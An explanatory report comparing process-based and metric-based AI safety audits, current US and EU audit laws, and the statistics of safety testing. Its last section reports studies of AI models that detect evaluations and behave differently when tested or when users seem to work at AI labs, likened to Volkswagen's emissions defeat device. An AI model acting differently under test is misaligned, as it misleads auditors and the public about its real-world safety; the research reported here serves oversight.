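# Process-only and metric-based AI audits: auditor discretion, competition between auditors and lax standards

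## What does a process-only audit inspect, and what does a metric-based one?

In an AI audit, a qualified person examines an AI system, or the company that develops it, to check whether the company's statements are true or whether the system or company meets a standard. The practice borrows from financial accounting, product testing and food inspection. Legislators have taken it up because general-purpose AI models might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and outsiders can see little of what developers do to prevent that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the evidence is confidential and takes expertise to read. Customers, insurers and officials therefore need someone to examine it for them.

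*The five elements*, a guide from the British accountancy institute ICAEW, names three parties to such an engagement: the practitioner (the auditor), the responsible party (here the AI developer) and the intended users, who rely on the report. Someone must also write the standard, whether a legislature, an agency, an industry body, the auditor or the developer itself. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that many decisions in AI standards are decisions about values, and that these belong with public bodies that answer to voters.

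In a process-only audit, the auditor inspects a developer's procedures, controls and records, and no rule requires a particular level of measured safety. In a metric-based audit, the auditor measures a safety property and passes or fails the system by comparing the result with a stated threshold. A safety property is any aspect of a system's behaviour that bears on harm and is in principle measurable, such as how often the system complies with a dangerous request. Both kinds fit the definition of an assurance engagement in the *Glossary* (2009) of an international auditing handbook, which covers evaluating a subject against criteria as well as measuring it.

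### One claim, two audits

Suppose a developer says that its new model will not help amateurs with dangerous biology.

A process auditor begins with the threat model, the document in which the developer's staff set out who might misuse the system, which steps the misuse would require, and where a chatbot's advice would matter. If it covers only trained virologists, it doesn't support the claim about amateurs. The auditor then reads the test plan to see what the staff meant to test, on which version of the model, and what result would have held up the release. The auditor also compares dates, and records a finding if a manager signed off on Tuesday on tests that finished on Thursday. An incident log with three reports of users obtaining laboratory instructions and no record of any response is also a finding. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, and for the second, a moderately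 thorough audit, they would add interviews with staff in several departments, because daily practice may differ from written policy.

A process-only audit doesn't require the auditor to ask how often the model gives dangerous help. The developer's own tests might show that the model complies with one dangerous request in ten. If the developer's procedure allows a vice-president to accept that figure, and the vice-president has signed off on it, the auditor will find no breach.

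The metric auditor needs the model and a test. The test might consist of 2,000 requests for help with dangerous biology, worded as an amateur would word them. The requests are held out, meaning the developer has never seen them, so nobody can have trained the model on them. The standard requires the model to refuse at least 99 percent. If the model complies with eight requests, it has refused 99.6 percent and passes, even if nobody at the company has ever written a threat model.

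Each audit can end in a pass or a fail, so there are four cases. When both end in a pass, an outsider has good reason to think the developer follows its procedures and the version under test behaves well on questions like those in the test. That is still less than the original claim. At a compliance rate of 0.4 percent, a person who makes 100 attempts has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one answer, if every attempt carries the same independent risk. The developer may also run other versions. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways a sound finding about one part can mislead about the whole. For example, the auditor may examine the flagship product while one customer receives a version with weaker guardrails, or an engineer may relax a filter the week after the test.

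Suppose instead that the process auditor finds everything in order but the model fails the test, complying with 100 of the 2,000 requests. The developer followed its procedures, but they did not work for this risk, unless the test wrongly counts harmless textbook answers as dangerous help. A customer who saw only the process audit would not learn that the model had failed the test.

A model may also pass the test while its developer fails the process audit because the test plan has no date and nobody signed the release. This combination is harder to interpret. The staff may do good work but keep poor records. They may also have been lucky, or have trained the model hard to refuse this one kind of request and looked at nothing else. An outsider has a result for one version and little reason to expect the same from the next.

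Failure on both audits is the clearest reason not to rely on the claim. It also makes the problem easier to fix, because the test shows that the model gives dangerous help and the records may show which control failed.

### Rules on plans, actions and results

Regulators often rely on procedures, even though the metric-based audit looks better on the biology example alone because it directly examines what the model does. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) explain in *Management-Based Regulation* when relying on procedures makes sense. They divide regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. Technology-based rules govern the firm's actions, for instance by requiring certain equipment. Performance-based rules govern its outputs and leave the means to the firm. Management-based rules govern its planning by requiring it to study its own hazards, write down how it will control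 them and keep records.

One of their main examples is a food safety system called HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points). Under 1996 US rules, a meat or poultry plant must work out where contamination could enter its process, set its own limit for each critical point, monitor those limits and correct any breach.

For AI, a technology rule might require every developer to install a particular filter on biology questions. A performance rule would require the 99 percent refusal rate, and a management rule would require the threat model and the test plan. Metric-based audits check compliance with performance rules, and process-only audits check compliance with management rules. A process-only audit can also cover a technology rule, in which case the auditor checks whether the filter is installed.

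In Coglianese and Lazer's analysis, the rule that suits an industry depends on how much its firms differ from one another and change over time, and on how much it costs the government to measure results or a good proxy for them. If most plants run the same stable technology, an agency can find out once what works and require it everywhere.

| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms unlike, or technology changing |
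|---|---|---|
| **Results cheap to measure** | Technology or performance rules | Performance rules |
| **Results costly to measure** | Technology rules | Management rules |

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, place AI in the bottom right-hand corner. They argue that AI tools serve too many purposes, change too quickly and can do harm in too many ways for an agency to specify the right designs or results in advance. They do allow for performance tests where the task is narrow. For example, a car's AI-assisted brakes can face the same test as any other brakes.

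The biology claim is hard to classify because the model is general-purpose, but the harm is specific enough for someone to write test questions about it. The argument from variety is also weaker for the few companies at the frontier than for AI as a whole, or for the more than 25,000 facilities under the US chemical-safety rule that Coglianese and Lazer studied. Speed of change is the stronger argument. If a refusal rate tracks real harm well, the agency has an easily measured proxy and a performance rule can work even for a fast-changing technology; otherwise, the agency has to inspect plans.

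An auditor who inspects a firm's plan may judge whether the plan is any good, or only whether the firm kept to it. Coglianese and Lazer model the difference from the firm's side. In their model, planning costs the firm *C*, and carrying out the plan brings it a net payoff *M*, which it learns only after planning. With no penalties, the firm plans if the expected payoff *E(M)* exceeds *C*, and carries out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive. If planning looks unprofitable beforehand but *M* turns out to be positive, the government only needs to require the planning. Massachusetts relied on this in a law that required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write reduction plans but not to carry them out. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

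If a regulator forces firms to act on what their planning uncovers but doesn't require them to plan, they may prefer not to plan. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a gain of $1 million. *E(M)* is $100,000, and the firm plans if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to adopt it at a cost of $2 million, *E(M)* falls to minus $100,000 and the firm would prefer not to plan.

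A similar incentive arises when an auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework, the published document describing how it assesses and limits severe risks. An Illinois law of July 2026 provides for this type of audit, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The more a developer promises in its framework, the more breaches an auditor can find. Even where a framework is compulsory, the developer can limit this risk by promising little in it.

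### Between the two ends

Many assessments fit neither definition exactly. An auditor may rerun a sample of the developer's tests to check whether the staff ran them as described, a method Brundage and colleagues recommend. This involves measurement, but the auditor is judging whether the developer's testing is sound, not whether the results meet an outside threshold. An auditor may also verify a single claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. The auditor then decides whether the claim is true, without judging whether that amount is safe.

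On the forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes assessors who generate facts from assessors who analyse evidence. The dangerous-capability tests of METR, a non-profit evaluator, and of the UK AI Security Institute generate facts. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk analysed evidence, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report* did both. A test that generates facts is a metric-based audit only if someone has said what number would count as a failure. Otherwise, readers must judge the result themselves. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) therefore advises evaluators to define the acceptable range before they run the test.

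Bogen arranges assessments from broad to narrow. In the broadest, people probe a system for harms that nobody has listed. In narrower ones, they examine one harm in depth or check a procedural requirement, and in the narrowest, they compare the system with a defined metric. Narrow assessments give clear answers but miss anything outside their scope. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent auditors to measure a specific bias metric in automated hiring tools. This makes companies easy to compare but, as Bogen argued in the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), is a poor way to discover new forms of discrimination.

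Regulators can also require both kinds of evidence. The US Department of Agriculture paired its HACCP plans with limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. Coglianese and Lazer explain that the limits were not enough on their own because inspectors test only a small number of samples and meat must sometimes leave the plant before the laboratory has results. In 2001, a federal appeals court held that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the department's authority because they partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant. An AI metric could face the same objection if its result depends on changes a customer made to the model after it left the developer.

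### Object, discretion and payment

Disputes about process-only and metric-based audits often conflate three separate choices: what the auditor inspects, how much discretion the auditor has, and who selects and pays the auditor. Discretion here means being able to reach different verdicts on the same facts without breaking a rule.

An audit may examine a model, the system around it or the company. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* has five categories, covering behavioural tests of a model, training, deployment, security and the governance of the institutions involved. These categories don't determine who does the audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats which risks to examine and whether to use company staff or outside specialists as separate questions.

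A process-only audit usually leaves the auditor more discretion than a metric-based one. But some process requirements are yes-or-no matters, such as whether a named officer signed the release before launch. US chemical-accident rules were partly specific, listing eight topics, from initial startup to equipment inspections, on which a plant had to write clear instructions. Massachusetts, by contrast, asked firms only for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. Coglianese and Lazer argue that vague criteria make it more likely that firms will capture some inspectors and exploit the ambiguity, while very specific criteria remove the flexibility that made management rules attractive.

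Metric auditors can have a lot of discretion too. Someone has to write the 2,000 biology questions and decide whether a reply that explains the general method but omits the quantities counts as a refusal. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define the metrics instead of accepting the company's selection. That guards against developers picking easy tests, but it also gives auditors more discretion.

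Who pays the auditor is a separate question from what the audit inspects. In some engagements the users of the report hire the auditor, as ICAEW's *Three party relationship* notes. Under the leading proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to assess AI developers, the state would choose the safety outcomes, but developers would typically select and pay the IVO. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises this arrangement as a conflict of interest. A scheme can therefore aim at results and still leave the auditor dependent on the client. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) likewise lists compromised selection and payment separately from diffuse performance standards.

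Discretion makes it easier for an auditor to favour the client that pays it. Coglianese and Lazer think private auditors probably have an incentive to be at least marginally more lax than government inspectors, because they want to satisfy their clients. With fixed questions, a fixed grading rule and a 99 percent threshold, an auditor who hopes for next year's contract can do little for the client short of misreporting the result. An auditor who may choose the questions, or must interpret a phrase such as "reasonable effort", can favour the client without breaking any rule.

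## What kind of audit do current laws and commitments ask for?

Most of the main laws and commitments on AI audits in the United States and the European Union have the auditor examine the developer's controls and records. None of them sets a measured level of safety that a frontier model must reach. Most let the developer choose and pay the auditor. They differ more in what happens after a bad report and in whether anyone supervises the auditor.

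### Illinois: a compulsory audit of compliance

Illinois was the first state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the drafters took many of the law's duties from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Those two laws make developers publish how they manage severe risks but don't require an audit.

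The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a "large frontier developer", whichever is later. To qualify, a company must train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with its affiliates, have earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine a trained model's behaviour) from theft, and managing risks from using its models internally. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their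 results.

The auditor's report must contain "a description of whether the large frontier developer has substantially complied" with Section 10. If the auditor finds "material deviations", the report describes and explains them and recommends improvements to the developer's procedures. It must also contain "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls", including whether the developer has put senior people in charge of them and given those people real power. The lead auditor signs the report, which also lists the staff who worked on it, their conflicts of interest and their methods.

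The Act requires developers to describe in their frameworks the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds. Developers choose these thresholds to identify dangerous capabilities, not to set a level of safety that a model must reach before release. If the framework lets a vice-president accept a model that complies with one dangerous request in ten, the auditor can still report substantial compliance.

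Section 10 also forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Because the audit covers the whole section, the auditor may have to check whether the developer's public claims are true, which could lead it to look harder at such a figure. A company that announced that its model refuses to help amateurs with biological weapons would have trouble reconciling that claim with a compliance rate of one in ten. But the auditor could find the contradiction by reading the company's test results, and the Act doesn't require anyone to run new tests. It gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit but doesn't separately mention access to the model. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

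The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't stop a developer from hiring a different auditor the following year.

A bad report has no automatic legal effect and can't stop a release. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The attorney general can then sue if, for example, the developer has failed to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so publicity may worry a developer more than the fine.

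No public body licenses these auditors or inspects their work. They must have relevant experience and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act's penalties apply to developers, so an auditor who wrote a careless report would face none of them.

### California: regulated auditors, voluntary audits

California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate IVOs, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. In August the Institute for Law & AI described SB 813 as a failed bill, but legislators passed an amended version at the end of that month.

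Both laws define a "covered AI audit" as an audit of "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for an AI system or model" where state law makes them necessary. This is close to the definition of a process-only audit. The "systems" could include a filter that blocks dangerous questions, but the definition doesn't require the auditor to measure how often the filter works.

The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in "identifying the metrics and methodologies" for doing so. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements and the criteria for designating IVOs. Applicants then propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they intend to use.

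The agency reviews these proposals, but the law doesn't require it to choose a metric or a passing score. Under the usual IVO proposal, the state chooses the safety outcomes. An earlier version of SB 813 was closer to that model because a state commission would have published standards for assessing AI systems, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Under the enacted version, one IVO could require a 99 percent refusal rate on 2,000 biology questions, another could accept 95 percent, and a third could just read the developer's test plan. The agency could designate all three if it found their methods credible.

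The agency has some ways to narrow these differences. It must consider existing standards when it writes the criteria, and it must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO on grounds such as conflicts of interest, poor documentation, misleading statements in audit reports and cybersecurity lapses.

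An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. But no developer has to engage an IVO, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. Failing to meet an IVO standard doesn't by itself make a developer liable. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the existence of an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer might therefore pay for an audit to improve its position in court or to reassure customers. A developer that expects a bad result can skip the audit. Each IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but the law doesn't require those reports to include its verdicts on particular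 systems.

AB 1405 is stricter about who may conduct audits. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering, according to the chaptered text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). To register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies information, including any accreditations, the standards it applies and its grounds for claiming its methods are accurate or valid. The law doesn't require the agency to examine the auditor's competence before issuing a registration number.

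A registered auditor must tell the client whether the client has "implemented and adhered to internal safety standards and protocols" within the scope of the audit. As in Illinois, the auditor mainly assesses the client against the client's own rules. The auditor must also describe each deficiency and, where appropriate, how the client could fix it. A useful provision requires the auditor to state what it did not assess and where it lacked evidence or access. The report goes to the client, and there is no general duty to publish it.

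The independence rules in AB 1405 are more detailed than those in the Illinois Act. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. A firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client on the matter under audit. The public can report misconduct to the agency, which may investigate and refer the case to the attorney general. The agency may also remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting and independence rules by following their own professional standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

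The California and Illinois schemes may overlap less than they appear to. Auditors who register in California must list the California laws under which they conduct covered audits, which implies that "state law" in the definition means California law. If so, someone who audits a San Francisco developer under the Illinois Act wouldn't need to register in California, though that developer will probably need an Illinois audit a year before the register takes effect.

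### The White House accord and bills in Congress

The most concrete commitment at the federal level is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed an accord on advanced AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that the external auditor assesses whether the company's internal controls are working and a board committee reviews the auditor's reports.

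This is a process audit that could easily come to involve measurement. Suppose a company has a monitor meant to stop its models from entering computer systems without permission. An auditor could read the monitor's specification and check that someone reviews its alerts. The auditor could also stage 100 forbidden attempts and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 83, the accord sets no minimum catch rate by which to judge that result.

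The signatories added dates in December. The administration's AI task force had adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. After a meeting with the task force on 3 December, the White House announced that the six companies would hire external auditors, form internal safety teams and announce how they will put controls in place by 31 December 2026. The controls aim "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. By 31 January 2027, each company must have minimum internal standards for the controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

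On this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor will check. That could help if the auditor points out gaps in a draft, but the two sides could also agree on the scope of the work before the public knows what the standards are. The December commitments are voluntary and, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set no date for the auditors to finish. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure, but not a fine.

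The accord's text left open the possibility that its steps would become law, and Congress has other proposals to consider, including the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The draft would require no licence for evaluators and would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's October report *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, although Anthropic called that wording imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

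Illinois lets developers follow federal rules instead of its own if the state's emergency management agency designates those rules. The agency can do so if it finds that they require substantially equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports, and address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. Both federal legislation and federal guidance can qualify. The accord as it stands would be unlikely to qualify, because it lacks several of Illinois's requirements, such as a duty to report serious incidents to a government.

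### Pilots and studies in other states

Connecticut will try out IVOs on a smaller scale. Section 33 of its SB 5 directs the Department of Consumer Protection to run an independent verification pilot, according to an April bill analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The pilot begins in July 2027, and the state has not yet approved any organisations for it. Applicants must define the risks they will assess, the acceptable level of each risk and the metrics they will use, according to BABL AI, an audit firm with a commercial interest in such schemes.

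That would be enough for a metric-based audit. For example, an applicant might write that a chatbot for teenagers may give harmful dieting advice in no more than one in 1,000 test conversations. This standard is testable, and a private applicant wrote it rather than the developer, but another applicant could choose one in 100. Whether the pilot produces comparable results will depend on how much the department requires of applicants before approving them.

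Virginia has so far ordered only a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* required the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to examine what a framework for IVOs would cost and, if the commission recommended one, whether the state could license IVOs and which agency might do so. The study also had to cover other states' practices and the methods evaluators currently use to judge whether safety measures work. The report was due on 1 November 2026.

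### Europe: product certificates and outside tests

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) treats specialised AI systems and general-purpose models differently. The provider of a specialised system for a "high-risk" use, such as screening job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. This procedure comes from European product safety law and is used to show that a product meets legal requirements. For AI, these include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

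For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself. A provider of biometric systems needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied recognised European standards or specifications. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the assessment follows the rules for those products, which often involve a notified body.

When a notified body assesses a system under the AI Act's own procedure, it examines the provider's quality management and technical documents, and it can ask for further tests or run them itself. The Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness but gives no figures and leaves the detail to technical standards. The provider chooses and pays the notified body. A refusal has more force than anything in the American laws, because the provider can't lawfully sell the system without the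 certificate. National authorities designate and monitor notified bodies and can withdraw their status.

General-purpose models don't go through this procedure. Their providers have separate duties under the Act and can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they meet those duties. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified, independent evaluators test its most advanced models, in addition to its own testing. The two main exceptions are when the company can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, and when it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

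These evaluators measure what the model does, but the company decides what result is acceptable. Under the code, it defines its own measurable risk tiers and agrees to go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable by those criteria. The European Commission's AI Office oversees the companies, but no licensing scheme covers the evaluators. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

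### From process to metric

The table lists instruments roughly in order from those closest to a process-only audit to those closest to a metric-based one. It excludes schemes that are still pilots, studies or drafts.

| Instrument | What the auditor inspects | Threshold | Who chooses and pays | After a bad result | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework; internal controls | Developer's own, for dangerous capabilities | Developer | Redacted report becomes public; attorney general may sue | No dedicated body |
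| California AB 1405 | Controls, processes or systems that state law makes necessary | None | Client may pay | Client receives a list of deficiencies | State agency, mainly after complaints; accountancy board for accountants |
| White House accord | Whether internal controls work | None | Company | Board committee reviews the report | No dedicated body |
| EU conformity assessment by a notified body | Quality management and technical documents, sometimes with tests | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Provider | No certificate, so no lawful sale | National authorities |
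| California SB 813 | Controls or system risks, by the IVO's own methods | Any that the IVO adopts | Developer, if it wants an audit | No automatic penalty; a court may consider the audit | State agency, which can remove an IVO |
| EU code of practice | The model's behaviour in tests | Company's own criteria | Company appoints the evaluator | Company should hold the model back if its criteria are not met | AI Office oversees the company, not the evaluator |

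Connecticut's pilot would belong near the bottom. On paper, it goes further than the EU code in one respect, because someone other than the developer sets the acceptable level of risk. But none of these instruments combines outside testing of a frontier model with a threshold set by a public body, and even New York City's bias audit law sets no passing score.

The audits with the strictest consequences also aren't the ones that measure AI systems most directly. A European notified body can keep a product off the market based largely on documents, while a California IVO could not stop a model's release even if it measured the model's behaviour and found it dangerous.

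Legislators have reasons not to set numerical requirements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the problem California faced with SB 53, the disclosure law on which Illinois built. Acting too early might lock in rules that don't work, but waiting could leave serious risks unaddressed. The state chose to let companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose evidence that officials could check and use in later laws. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out a difficulty beyond the shortage of evidence, which is that evaluators still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they want to know.

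## Can the safety of an AI system be measured well enough to pass or fail it?

When a standard fixes both the test and the passing threshold, an auditor can do little to favor a client except misreport the result. Auditors do lie about numbers, as pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did, but someone else can expose the lie by rerunning the test. No one can check an auditor's impression that a company's safety staff have enough authority in the same way. Numbers also let outsiders compare developers. If one company's model complies with four dangerous requests in 1,000 and a rival's complies with 40, a customer can see which did better on that test without knowing anything about auditing.

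### What a usable metric needs

A metric is valid if it tracks the harm that people care about. Refusals of dangerous biology requests matter only to the extent that they keep help from someone who would misuse it. The refusal rate loses validity if the test questions ask for facts found in any textbook, or if the model refuses a blunt request but answers five innocent-looking ones that together give the same help.

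A metric is reliable if repeated tests of the same model give about the same result. Results vary because chatbots choose their words partly at random, graders disagree about partial answers, and some sets of questions are easier than others. Suppose a model's true rate of complying with requests it should refuse is 1.2 percent, while a 99 percent standard allows only 1 percent. On a fresh set of 2,000 such requests, the model still has about a one-in-four chance of complying 20 times or fewer and passing.

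Its developer can improve those odds. If the company submits five lightly retrained versions with the same true rate, and each faces new questions, the chance that at least one passes is about three in four. Something similar happened on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two chatbots' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4. The experimental version that Meta promoted at launch ranked second, and the publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena measures popularity, not safety, but a safety test that let developers submit many versions and report the best would have the same weakness.

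Finally, a pass-or-fail test needs a threshold that someone can defend. If 10,000 people a year each make one dangerous request, a 99 percent refusal rate leaves 100 answers. That may be tolerable if the requests are for insults, but not if they are about pathogens. An official who can't estimate how many people will ask, or how much harm an answer does, has little basis for choosing 99 percent over 99.9.

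### How many clean tests are enough?

For the worst harms, a regulator would want a failure rate far below 1 percent, and the number of tests needed rises accordingly. Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability *p*. The probability that it gets through *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

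(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures, 3,000 tests support the claim "below 1 in 1,000", and 3 million support "below 1 in a million". One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the auditor then needs about 4,700 tests in total to support "below 1 in 1,000".

The 2,000-question biology test is big enough for its purpose. A model that complied with eight of the requests has a true compliance rate below about 0.7 percent, with 95 percent confidence, which is under the 1 percent limit. Sending 3 million short questions to a chatbot is also feasible, but grading the answers at a minute each would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. An AI grader is much faster but makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, people must check 300 false alarms, and they won't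 see any dangerous answers it misses.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If someone writes 30 questions and rewords each one 100 times, the resulting 3,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests. If the system passed them all, the results would then support an upper bound on its failure rate of about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

The tests must also resemble real use, which is the hardest assumption to satisfy. An attacker rewords a request until something works, rather than picking requests at random, and may then post the successful wording online. The failure rate for everyone who copies it could be close to 100 percent, even if the model passed 3 million tests that didn't include that wording.

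A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. One detailed answer about making a pathogen proves that the model can give such answers, while thousands of refusals show only that it rarely does so under the conditions of the test.

### Products that behave better under test

Volkswagen exploited the difference between test conditions and real use. In model years 2009 to 2015, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software designed to pass the official emissions test. In that test, a car drives on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. According to a September 2015 notice of violation from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The emissions controls worked fully during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to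 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The metric was good in most respects, since nitrogen oxides damage the lungs and the laboratory instruments measured them accurately. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, uncovered the problem by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. A Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit when tested on rollers in the laboratory.

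An AI model may behave differently under test even if no engineer intends it to, because many models can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of commercial models, the newest scored highest.

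It is less clear whether models act on this ability. *SayDo* (2026) tests models on hazardous robot tasks, partly by having them control a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes where its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, and in 39 percent of the others. If the same ratio held for the biology test, a model that complied with 1.5 percent of dangerous requests in real use would comply with about 0.9 percent during the test and pass.

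That comparison may exaggerate the effect of recognising a test, because the most blatant hazards may both look like tests and be the ones the model would refuse anyway. *SayDo* also reports that recognising a test had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be correct, but concluded that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

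*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises several experiments that tried to isolate how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, with conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted text into the reasoning of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found that explicit remarks about being tested had little effect on the models' behaviour. In another study, reasoning about being tested made models less likely to take covert actions, so some of the apparent benefit of safety training may have come from models recognising the test.

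A model's compliance also seems to depend on which kind of test it infers it is in. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. Recognising a test could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so an auditor can't correct the score by a fixed amount. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

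Auditors can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal the problem either. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* The study kept the tasks the same but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this is no longer visible in newer ones.

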